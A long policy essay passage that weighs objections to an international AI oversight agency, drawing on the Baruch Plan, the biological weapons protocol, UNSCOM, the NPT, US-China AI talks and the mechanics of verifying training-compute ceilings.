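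The critic's best reply is that supervision works only if somebody can compel a company that breaks the limit to stop, which gives the system power over the company. Without that power, the agency could only document violations. This is a real difficulty for supporters of a weak body, but member states could enforce the limit instead of the agency, by prosecuting their own companies or refusing to sell chips to a country that cheats. The power would then remain with governments, mostly the strongest ones. A small country might find that no better, but it already lives with powerful neighbours and would not be facing a new world authority.

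An agency's power over individuals would depend on what it had to inspect. An agency that inspected only large data centres would have little power over ordinary people, whereas one that had to search home computers for dangerous AI would have a great deal. If supervision can be limited to the largest developers, the argument fails to show that an agency with global reach would have power over everybody.

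### Growth of the mandate

Critics have an unusually good reason to expect an AI agency's mandate to grow. If a treaty covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, members will have to revise it as methods improve, or it will become useless. A serious accident would add pressure to extend the agency's powers, and few politicians would have a reason to reduce them even after a decade without one. Bostrom describes a similar process inside countries, where collecting data becomes steadily cheaper and more convenient until a government needs only "one more turn of the screw" to reach total surveillance.

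Still, mandates can shrink or end. In 2007 the UN Security Council closed the inspectorate it had created to look for banned weapons in Iraq. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have taken on new tasks over the decades, but their member states have kept considerable control over which ones. An AI agency would also depend on the United States and China for much of its access, and either could obstruct an expansion it disliked.

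So the claim that the mandate will expand and never shrink is too strong. Critics could instead argue that even a modest chance of the body growing into something dangerous may be reason enough to reject it, if nobody could then reverse that growth. This makes removal and exit more important questions than growth.

### Removing the body, or leaving it

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gives the fullest account of why a world government might be impossible to remove. A totalitarian regime outlives its rulers only if their successors are equally committed to it. In a draft passage posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that foreign rivals make that commitment hard to maintain. To avoid falling dangerously behind freer countries, a totalitarian state must expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their belief in the system. A world state would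 have no freer countries to keep up with, so he concludes that "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government".

In an essay for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Ilya Somin points out that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. He also expects voters, who already know little about their national governments, to be even less able to supervise a global one. Bostrom concedes much of this. He calls a world order under one government a "single point of failure" because, if a bad ideology took hold, the rulers might never allow an experiment that showed people a better way.

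These are strong arguments against a world government, but an AI inspectorate would leave nearly 200 states in place, with their own laws, police and armies. People could still emigrate, and a totalitarian state would still have freer rivals. Caplan's phrase about movement in the direction of world government is meant to cover smaller steps, but taken literally it would also count against the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. Such steps are presumably most dangerous when they give a body coercive power that its members cannot take back.

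States have also left demanding security agreements. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. American voters could not dismiss the head of an AI agency, but they could elect a president who would withdraw from it. A small country that imported all its chips might find leaving much harder. The claim that no country can safely leave is therefore least true of the United States, whose government emphasizes the danger most.

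The argument would be more convincing if the international body itself held the most capable AI systems, for example because members had closed their own laboratories and moved the work to a joint one. The body might then become stronger than the states that created it. The governments now calling for oversight of AI have not proposed this, but the United States made a comparable proposal for nuclear energy in 1946.

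### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, an under secretary of state, published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired its board of consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants considered leaving nuclear plants in national hands and sending inspectors, but decided this would not give reliable security. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch many places and guess at intentions. They instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous activities itself and leave the safer ones to nations.

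Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. The authority he proposed would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also control supplies of uranium and thorium. Baruch added that violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate system of control was operating.

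The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite sequence. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and each would punish violations under its own law. Over the following months he defended the veto as part of the agreement among the great powers on which the UN rested. In March 1947 he told the Security Council that an authority with such extensive ownership would interfere in the economic life of other countries. The Soviet Union expected a majority of the authority's members to be unfriendly to it and would not let them decide the fate of its economy. It also objected that, during the transition, the United States would keep its bombs while others gave up control of their materials.

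Gromyko objected mainly to other governments being able to outvote his own, and much less to international officials. His objection had substance, since the United States could count on far more votes in the UN at the time. Stalin also had a reason to refuse whatever the terms, because his scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. In June 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic international inspection, but it still rejected international ownership and punishments it could not veto.

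The plan supports the structural argument up to a point. Well-informed people asked what kind of supervision would work, rejected inspection as insufficient, and proposed an international owner with worldwide reach. Baruch's punishments would have made defiance unsafe. The authority would have had great power from the start, without any expansion of its mandate. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on how much inspectors would need to see to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

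Later events support the argument less well. States never created Baruch's authority. In 1957 they founded the IAEA, which inspects the world's nuclear industry without owning it, and it has not become anything like a world government. It has also not kept nuclear weapons from every state that wanted them. Nine states have them, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and non-proliferation efforts for keeping the number so low. The consultants were right that inspection would leave gaps, but it has been worthwhile despite them.

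In 1946 the leading country proposed international control, and its rival suspected a plan to preserve that lead. In 2026 the leading country refuses international control, partly because it expects to lose its lead under it. The rival in 1946 and the leader in 2026 both objected to outside authority, but each objection also suited that government's competitive position.

### Concentration without a supervisory body

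Supporters of supervision reply that refusing it would not keep control of AI dispersed. Guterres's warning that a few companies are taking power from governments supports this reply. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, made a similar point at the Security Council in September 2025, when he warned states not to cede their sovereignty "to companies or the models they deploy" (transcript, United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

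The heads of two of those companies largely agreed. At the Security Council, Amodei said no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI said decisions of this importance should not belong to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also warned, in The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"*, that a company or country which trusts only itself with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else". This resembles Thiel's worry about fear, but Altman applies it to whoever already has the technology. Both executives have an interest in appearing responsible, though the danger they described comes partly from their own companies.

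The counter-argument refutes one assumption behind much of the criticism, that nobody would have global control without an international body. If one company or government gained a decisive lead in AI, people elsewhere could not vote it out. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States and has no vote there. Kratsios's answer, national legislation, could work well for Americans, because Congress can regulate the leading companies. Kenya's parliament can regulate how Kenyans use a model but has little influence over what an American laboratory trains.

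Even the American answer depends on whether the government acts. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, and Trump signed it too. James Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. However, Kratsios told the Security Council that the government had also worked with the laboratories on testing new models and clarified how existing law applies to harmful uses, according to MeriTalk.

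None of this rebuts the premises of the structural argument. A global body could be dangerous even if a corporate monopoly was dangerous too, and a badly designed body could create both dangers. For example, a body that limited new models but left existing ones alone might protect the leading companies. Competition law and the open models that Delangue favours can also disperse power without any supervisory body. But if AI ever did resemble Bostrom's easy bomb, open models would make it available to everyone.

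Caplan's point about rivals supports both sides of this argument. Several companies in several countries compete with one another, and a government can still break one up, whereas a world authority would have no competitor. But the competition may not last. Trump himself describes AI as a race that somebody wins. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* adds that the country in second place would have a strong incentive to cripple the leader's programme before the race ended, by force if necessary.

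### Comparing the risks

Critics can grant all of this and still think the worst outcome of supervision, a lasting totalitarian world government, is bad enough to rule it out. In a passage from his chapter that he reproduced on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork. The figure also covers every possible route to such a government, so it does not estimate the risk from an AI agency.

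Somin's estimate is more useful here because it assumes that a world government already exists. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would then be "far less than 50%". He adds that even a small risk of such a terrible outcome should make people hesitate. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to a catastrophe caused by AI, so the two risks have to be compared.

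A simple calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Let *g* be the amount by which creating the agency raises the probability of a world government, and *t* the probability that such a government becomes totalitarian. Let *r* be the amount by which the agency lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and *c* the amount by which it lowers the probability that a company or a single state gains lasting control. If all these outcomes are equally bad and do not overlap, the agency reduces the total danger when

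*r* + *c* > *g* × *t*

Suppose, for illustration, that *g* is 1% and *t* is 20%. Their product is 0.2%, so the agency would need to lower the other two dangers by more than 0.2 percentage points. Someone who takes Bengio's warnings seriously will probably think a competent agency could do that. Someone who shares Trump's view of those warnings will put *r* near zero. And if the agency's rules protected the leading companies, *c* would be negative, and even a very small chance of world government would count decisively against the agency.

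Much of the disagreement about global control is therefore about how dangerous AI is. The agency's design also matters. A narrow mandate would lower *g*, because a body that cannot make rules or impose penalties is further from being a government. But it would also lower *r* if it left the agency too weak to help stop anyone.

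## Objections about rivals, secrets and unequal treatment

A government that does not fear a world state may still stay out of a supervisory body because it expects another country to gain. A country with a lead in AI may lose more from shared rules than its rivals do. Inspections may reveal a country's secrets, and rules agreed now may keep countries that are behind from catching up. Each objection needs its own reply, and a design that satisfies one government can make another's objection stronger.

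### The leader's objection

After Xi's visit in September 2026, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to The Irish Times. That remark is about sharing, where the country that knows more teaches more than it learns. He also objected to limits, saying that people who want brakes on AI want to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

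An equal limit can restrict the leader more than its rivals. Suppose American companies train their largest models with 100 units of compute and Chinese companies with 40, and a treaty sets the limit at 100. The American companies have to stop expanding their training runs immediately, while the Chinese companies can more than double theirs before they reach the limit. Once they reach it, the 2.5-to-1 American advantage in compute disappears.

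Whether that is a bad bargain depends on what the lead achieves. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports Trump's view that winning the competition would help to address the risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

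This argument has some merit, because a country that is well ahead can slow down and test carefully without being overtaken. But Trump also said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", and a lead allows more careful testing only if the leader is willing to slow down. A lead also doesn't protect Americans from an accident in an American laboratory.

The objection is weaker if the lead is about to shrink, because a country can get better terms while it is still ahead. Bessent and Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, disagree about the lead, and each has a reason to say what he does. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Tao and Sun (2026) report in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that Xiang thinks American companies are anxious because China has caught up.

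A treaty can also set unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. This met the leading powers' objection for more than a decade, but Japan resented its lower limit and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An AI treaty that protected the American lead in the same way would probably create the same resentment in China.

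Supporters of a limit would have to convince a leading country that it would be safer if both sides held back than if both raced, even after losing part of its lead. They would also have to show that its rival could not secretly carry on. Verification helps only with the second point. The limit itself would reduce the country's lead, whichever organisation checked compliance, so a narrow mandate does little to answer this objection. A body that only studied the science would avoid most of the objection, because it would limit nobody.

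### What the US-China channel commits either side to

The US government accepts some cooperation with its main rival. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks left out US controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Both governments confirmed the alert channel after the summit that week (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

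They also agreed on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the White House did not make clear which incidents would call for an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments' public statements do not oblige either country to admit inspectors, slow down or act on a warning.

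Even a willing government might have little information to send. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, observe that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, several agencies share oversight of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. Lee and Hedlin conclude that both countries need domestic reforms before the channel can work well.

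Bessent described a somewhat wider programme on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The Chinese foreign ministry was more cautious. It spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific restrictions on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

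The leaders' meeting was separate from the next round of the AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments set that round for 27 November and that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first one in September. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

The rivalry continued in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, when the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Trump also again rejected global AI regulation at the Asia-Pacific summit there, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A leading country gives up little by exchanging warnings and testing methods, which may be why his government accepts it.

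### Enough access to verify, enough to harm

Rivals that distrust each other need monitoring to detect cheating on an arms agreement, but that monitoring can also reveal where a state keeps its forces or how weak they are, which a rival can use in an attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) use this problem to explain why states so often pay for arms races that both sides could avoid by agreement.

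In simplified form, let *v* be the least access that would convince the other side that nobody is cheating. Let *s* be the most access that the inspected state can allow before what it reveals endangers it. An agreement is possible only if

*v* ≤ *s*

If *v* is greater than *s*, every possible inspection is either too weak to reassure one side or too revealing for the other to accept. Both governments may sincerely want the limit and still fail to agree. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

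The two quantities depend on what inspectors are looking for. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), some agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to count missiles. Missile silos are large and hard to move, so *v* was low and inspectors didn't have to go inside. AI is harder to verify because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot tell what its chips are computing.

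The possible harm also differs from that of missile inspections, because someone who copies an AI model's files has the model itself, not just knowledge of where it is. A training method worth billions of dollars might fit on a few pages. Supporters of AI verification therefore put much of their hope in technical methods that confirm one fact about a training run and reveal nothing else, and in managed access, which lets a host shield unrelated secrets during an inspection.

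Baker concludes that secrecy concerns about AI chips could become as manageable as those about nuclear sites were, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect the chips. He notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the superpowers even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. These disclosures show that states will sometimes reveal very sensitive facts, but Baker's condition is a large one, and the inspection methods for AI may not work.

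### The biological weapons protocol

The United States has already rejected one inspection system, partly to protect secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add one, and in 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text. States would have declared certain sites, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants, and an international organisation would have visited some of them and investigated alleged violations.

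On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that his government would not support the text and that more drafting could not save it. He gave three main reasons:

- **It would not catch cheats.** Biologists use the same organisms and equipment for vaccines and for weapons, and a government with a secret programme could keep it away from declared sites.
- **It would expose secrets.** Visits and declarations could reveal how the United States defended itself against germ attacks, and could give away confidential information belonging to drug and biotechnology companies.
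- **It could weaken export controls.** Some countries hoped to use the agreement against the restrictions that supplier states place on dangerous biological materials and equipment.

The first two reasons are consistent, because inspections can find out too little and still reveal too much. This is Coe and Vaynman's problem in practice. An inspector who has to decide whether a fermenter makes vaccine or anthrax may need details of the process that the company wants to keep secret. According to Mahley, the protocol gave inspectors less access than they needed to verify compliance (*v*) but more than was safe for secrets (*s*).

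Supporters of the protocol, including several American allies, reasonably replied that inspections were meant to make cheating riskier and more expensive and to get governments used to explaining what their laboratories did, not to find every weapon. This would lower *v*, because a state can settle for less certainty if the alternative is no inspections.

Six weeks after Mahley's speech, the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects. In one, officials built a small germ factory from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same. The government considered the projects defensive and legal, but another country that discovered such a plant on its own might have suspected otherwise. The secrets a state most wants to protect can be the ones other states have most reason to check, and the same could be true of a military AI laboratory.

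The negotiations collapsed and the members never adopted the protocol. In September 2025, however, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the same convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part. He did not explain how the system would work, but software that analysed trade records, satellite images and scientific publications might reduce the need to visit private sites. Other states would have to trust the software, so they would probably ask to inspect it.

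A year before Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI, he was willing to check other states' compliance with a treaty, and presumably his own country's too. That makes it hard to read his objection as one to international verification in general. The proposal does not commit him to inspections of AI, though, where the United States has a much larger lead to protect.

### Spying through the UN inspectors in Iraq

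In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM's inspectors supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, and in 1995 their questions about imported bacterial growth medium helped force Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons.

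Iraqi officials moved documents and equipment to hide them, so UNSCOM needed help that only national intelligence services could give. Governments lent it experts, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes on its behalf. From 1996, some inspectors also carried radio scanners to listen to the Iraqi units organising the concealment. UNSCOM's leaders approved this because it helped them search for weapons. But several of those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so whoever analysed the recordings could learn about his security arrangements.

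Another operation went further. In March 1999 Barton Gellman of the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had hidden agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams for three years. According to his sources, the Americans intercepted Iraqi military communications through radio relays that UNSCOM had installed for its monitoring cameras, and did not tell UNSCOM. US officials had earlier acknowledged some eavesdropping but said it was meant to help the inspectors.

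In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four nights. Their targets included the security organisations around Saddam as well as suspected weapons sites. It is still uncertain how much the planners used information from inspections, but Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and now had much better grounds. UNSCOM left just before the bombing and never returned. Inspections resumed only in November 2002, under a new organisation whose staff were paid by the UN rather than lent by governments.

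Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how the trade-off between openness and security can lead to war. Saddam Hussein had given up most of his banned weapons by the mid-1990s, but full openness would have told his enemies where to strike. By holding back, he convinced them that he still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

UNSCOM is an imperfect precedent for an AI body. The Security Council imposed it on a defeated country, and its most powerful supporter was openly hostile to the government under inspection. The United States could negotiate far better terms for itself. But UNSCOM's mandate was already specific and did not authorise spying for a member state. The leak came through borrowed staff and equipment, and a narrower mandate would not have prevented it.

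A convincing response to the secrecy objection would therefore have to cover people and information as well as the mandate. The international body would need a way to answer the agreed question without exposing the model, preferably one that hostile experts have already tried to defeat. It would also need inspectors who do not report to their own governments, equipment that the host can examine, and limits on who receives the raw data. A short list of permitted questions helps because it gives inspectors fewer reasons to look around, but answering even one narrow question may require very close access.

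### Two classes of state

Countries that are behind in AI have the opposite complaint to Trump's. They fear that an international regime would make the leaders' temporary advantage permanent in law. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so a treaty that lets some states do what it forbids to others needs special justification. If the leaders could keep their existing models and chips while latecomers accepted limits, the latecomers would give up the chance to become equals.

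The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did something very similar. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that deadline, and a country that tested later cannot qualify. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections, which the treaty does not require of the five.

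In return, the treaty recognises the other countries' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. West Germany and other industrial countries also worried that inspections would put only their own companies at a disadvantage. To reassure them, President Lyndon Johnson offered in December 1967 to let the IAEA inspect American civilian plants, except those important to national security.

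Over 180 countries eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, which suggests that states will accept an unequal treaty if it also restrains their neighbours. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. But the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. India never joined, and in 1998 its future foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". A government asked to sign an AI treaty with two classes of member could reasonably doubt any promise that the privileged members would give up their advantages later.

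China often argues from equality. Its July 2026 position paper for the UN said that every country may choose its own path in developing AI, and that no country should pursue technological monopolies or "exclusive arrangements", as Tao and Sun report. Ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council in September that "exclusive small circles", by which he meant the US-led Pax Silica, serve a few powers that want to monopolise the technology. A year earlier, China had warned that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Iraq, speaking for the G77 group of developing countries and China, wanted the UN to address gaps in infrastructure and skills.

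China also has its own interests, and CSIS suggests that it sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence. China is in the privileged group of states under the nuclear treaty, and it would probably be in a similar group under AI rules if the two leading AI powers wrote them between themselves. Its complaint about monopolies would then apply to China as well. That does not make the complaint wrong for Kenya or Brazil, which have far less influence over either power.

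Countries are also treated unequally without a treaty, and not only through US controls on chip exports. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, report that in June 2026 the United States moved to bar non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company then suspended access everywhere. A country in the lower class of an AI treaty might still be better off than it is now if the treaty guaranteed it a supply of chips or access to models in exchange for accepting limits.

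Whether a treaty would freeze the leader's advantage depends on its rules. The equal limit in the earlier example would let China catch up in compute, although the leader might still have better methods. A treaty that licensed existing companies and refused newcomers would freeze the advantage almost completely. Under the nuclear treaty, inspectors check the states without weapons, whereas an AI body that checked the largest training runs would spend most of its time in the United States and China. Poorer countries would mainly be accepting a limit on what they might build later.

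Supporters who want to win over these countries would need to show that the same limits and inspections apply to the leaders and to existing models, and that latecomers receive real benefits. They would also need a procedure that gives latecomers a say in revising the limits. A body that only verifies compliance cannot provide any of this, because states decide it when they write the rules. If the rules are unequal, the body will still lend them its authority, even though it does not enforce them.

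Even a purely scientific body has to decide which countries' scientists to appoint. CSIS reports that when the UN set up its AI panel, many developing countries insisted that states should have a say in shaping it, while Western governments generally preferred independent experts chosen on merit.

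## The reply that monitoring is not governing

Supporters of a narrow mandate answer the fear of outside authority by arguing that governments still make every decision if the body only collects and reports information. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, made a similar argument at a Seattle conference in May 2026. He called AI governance a "sovereign decision" and said the UN would not tell countries how to regulate, according to GeekWire (2026).

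Gill was describing the UN's scientific panel and its dialogue among governments, neither of which inspects anything. Guterres has asked for more. He wants the dialogue to help with "aligning rules" between countries, as CSIS quotes him. In September he also welcomed the Finnish-Norwegian call for an institution that could set standards as well as enable verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). A critic could fairly ask which of the two men speaks for the UN. But Gill's principle can be judged on its merits, and for an inspectorate the argument would run as follows:

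1. States write the rule and agree to follow it.
2. The body finds out what states and companies are doing, and reports it.
3. A report does not change what anyone may lawfully do.
4. States decide what to do about a report.
5. So the authority to govern AI never leaves the states.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar division of labour. Each government would regulate its own AI companies, and an International AI Agency would help to harmonise and monitor the national systems.

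### Five steps and three designs

Suppose a treaty forbids any single training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. (Belfield describes this figure as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny of a model, whereas here it is a ceiling.) Applying the treaty takes five steps: making the rule, collecting data about what companies are doing, interpreting the data to estimate the compute used, judging whether a company complied, and responding if it did not.

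The body could stop after collecting the data, or either its permanent staff (the secretariat) or a council of member states could go on to issue a finding.

| Step | Data without judgement | Finding by the secretariat | Finding by a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the rule | States, by treaty | States, by treaty | States, by treaty |
| Collect data | The body's staff | The body's staff | The body's staff |
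| Interpret the data | Each state for itself | The secretariat | The secretariat, though the council may disagree |
| Judge compliance | Each state for itself | The secretariat | The council |
| Respond | States | States | States |

The main strength of the reply is that states make the rule and choose the response in every design. The designs differ in who determines the facts, which can be hard to establish.

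Inspectors might find 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips at an American data centre, with records showing that they ran for 100 days on one model. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format, so the site could have done at most 2.1 × 10^26 operations. In practice, chips run well below their maximum speed. At 30% of that speed, the total would be 6.4 × 10^25 and the company would have obeyed the treaty, but at 50% it would be 1.07 × 10^26 and the company would have broken it. If every speed between the two were equally likely, the chance of a violation would be about one in six.

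If the body supplies only data, it sends all members the number of chips and the running time, much as the test-ban organisation passes on its sensor readings. Washington may conclude that the company complied while Beijing concludes the opposite, and neither opinion has official standing. This protects the United States from anyone else's verdict. However, many smaller members would have few people able to analyse the data, so they would probably rely on a powerful ally's analysis.

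A finding by the secretariat would give all members the same answer, from officials who are supposed to serve no single country. But an international official would then be ruling on whether the United States had kept its promise, which is what opponents of delegation object to. A council would leave the finding to governments, but rivals could then outvote the accused state, which is the objection to pooling. If the accused state had a veto, it could block any finding against itself.

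Research on verification has mostly left this choice open. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. They leave to future work what powers an international institution should have and how it should make its main decisions.

### Discretion in the monitoring itself

Even a body that makes no findings has choices to make, and some of them affect who is caught.

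The treaty's central term, "a single training run", is hard to define. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model from scratch, then another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. If this counts as one run, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 breaks the treaty, but if it counts as two, both are legal.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, try to deal with this problem in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs and 10^23 on training that comes after a model's initial training. A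 company could still ask whether three later rounds of 8 × 10^22 FLOP each count as one run or three. Chips can also work faster with less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the total number of operations or their equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

States can settle many such questions in the treaty, but they will not foresee all of them. In a new case, inspectors could report the result under each reading of the treaty, such as 1.2 × 10^26 if it counts as one run, or 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 if it counts as two. Governments would then choose the reading. This would keep the inspectors out of lawmaking, but companies would not know in advance what was legal.

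Ambiguous data cause more trouble, because under a numerical rule there is very little left to judge once the data have been interpreted. If the secretariat publishes a best estimate of 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, anyone can compare it with the ceiling. An official who assumes that the chips ran at 50% of their maximum speed, rather than 30%, can therefore in effect decide whether the state complied. A mandate that let officials interpret data but forbade them to judge compliance would protect a state much less than it appears to.

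Some of the necessary assumptions are not technical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, and inspectors confirm enough of the record to show that the unconfirmed chip time could not have supported a forbidden run.

Suppose inspectors can account for 60% of the chip time at the site with 25,000 chips. Even if the chips ran at 50% of maximum speed for the other 40%, they would perform only 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, safely below the ceiling. But if the country has three such sites and they secretly worked together, the unexplained total is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state that wanted to cheat would spread a run over many sites in this way. Whether to add the three sites together depends partly on how far one trusts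 the government, which instruments cannot measure.

The body could report a range of estimates and the assumptions behind it, and the treaty could set the standard of proof. For example, the treaty might count a violation only if the whole range lies above the ceiling. That protects companies from false accusations but allows some cheating. If the body knew only that chips ran at between 30% and 50% speed, a company that really ran its chips at 50% could use almost 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before the bottom of the range reached the ceiling. Governments would disagree about how much cheating to risk, but they could settle the question before any case arose.

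Selecting sites also gives the inspectors some power. If there are forty large data centres and staff for ten visits a year, whoever draws up the list decides which companies have their work disrupted and their secrets put at risk. A lottery would remove most of this discretion by giving each site a one in four chance of a visit every year. But inspectors couldn't act on good tips, so states would probably want a separate procedure for visits based on suspicion. Scher and colleagues propose that an executive council approve these visits by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection at home. This protects their sovereignty but makes the inspections much less useful.

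One of Belfield's suggestions would contradict the third premise, that a report does not change what anyone may lawfully do. Under it, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified the country's regulation of frontier AI, so the certificate would work as an import licence.

Even without such a penalty, a published finding could cost a company customers before its government had time to show that the inspectors were wrong. A rival government might also use the finding as an excuse to break the limit. A right to reply before publication would reduce the risk to the company. Confidential reports to governments would go further, but then the public could not check whether its own government had ignored a violation.

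States could therefore limit most of this discretion by drafting carefully. But all these remedies depend on the rule staying as they wrote it.

### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. If the amount needed for a given result falls by a factor of *k* each year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP when the treaty begins will take

10^26 / *k*^*t*

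after *t* years. With *k* = 3, this is about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A company that stays at the legal limit of 10^26 can by then train a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10^26, far more than the treaty allowed. So if states set the ceiling to keep a dangerous level of ability out of reach, it has to fall or it loses its purpose.

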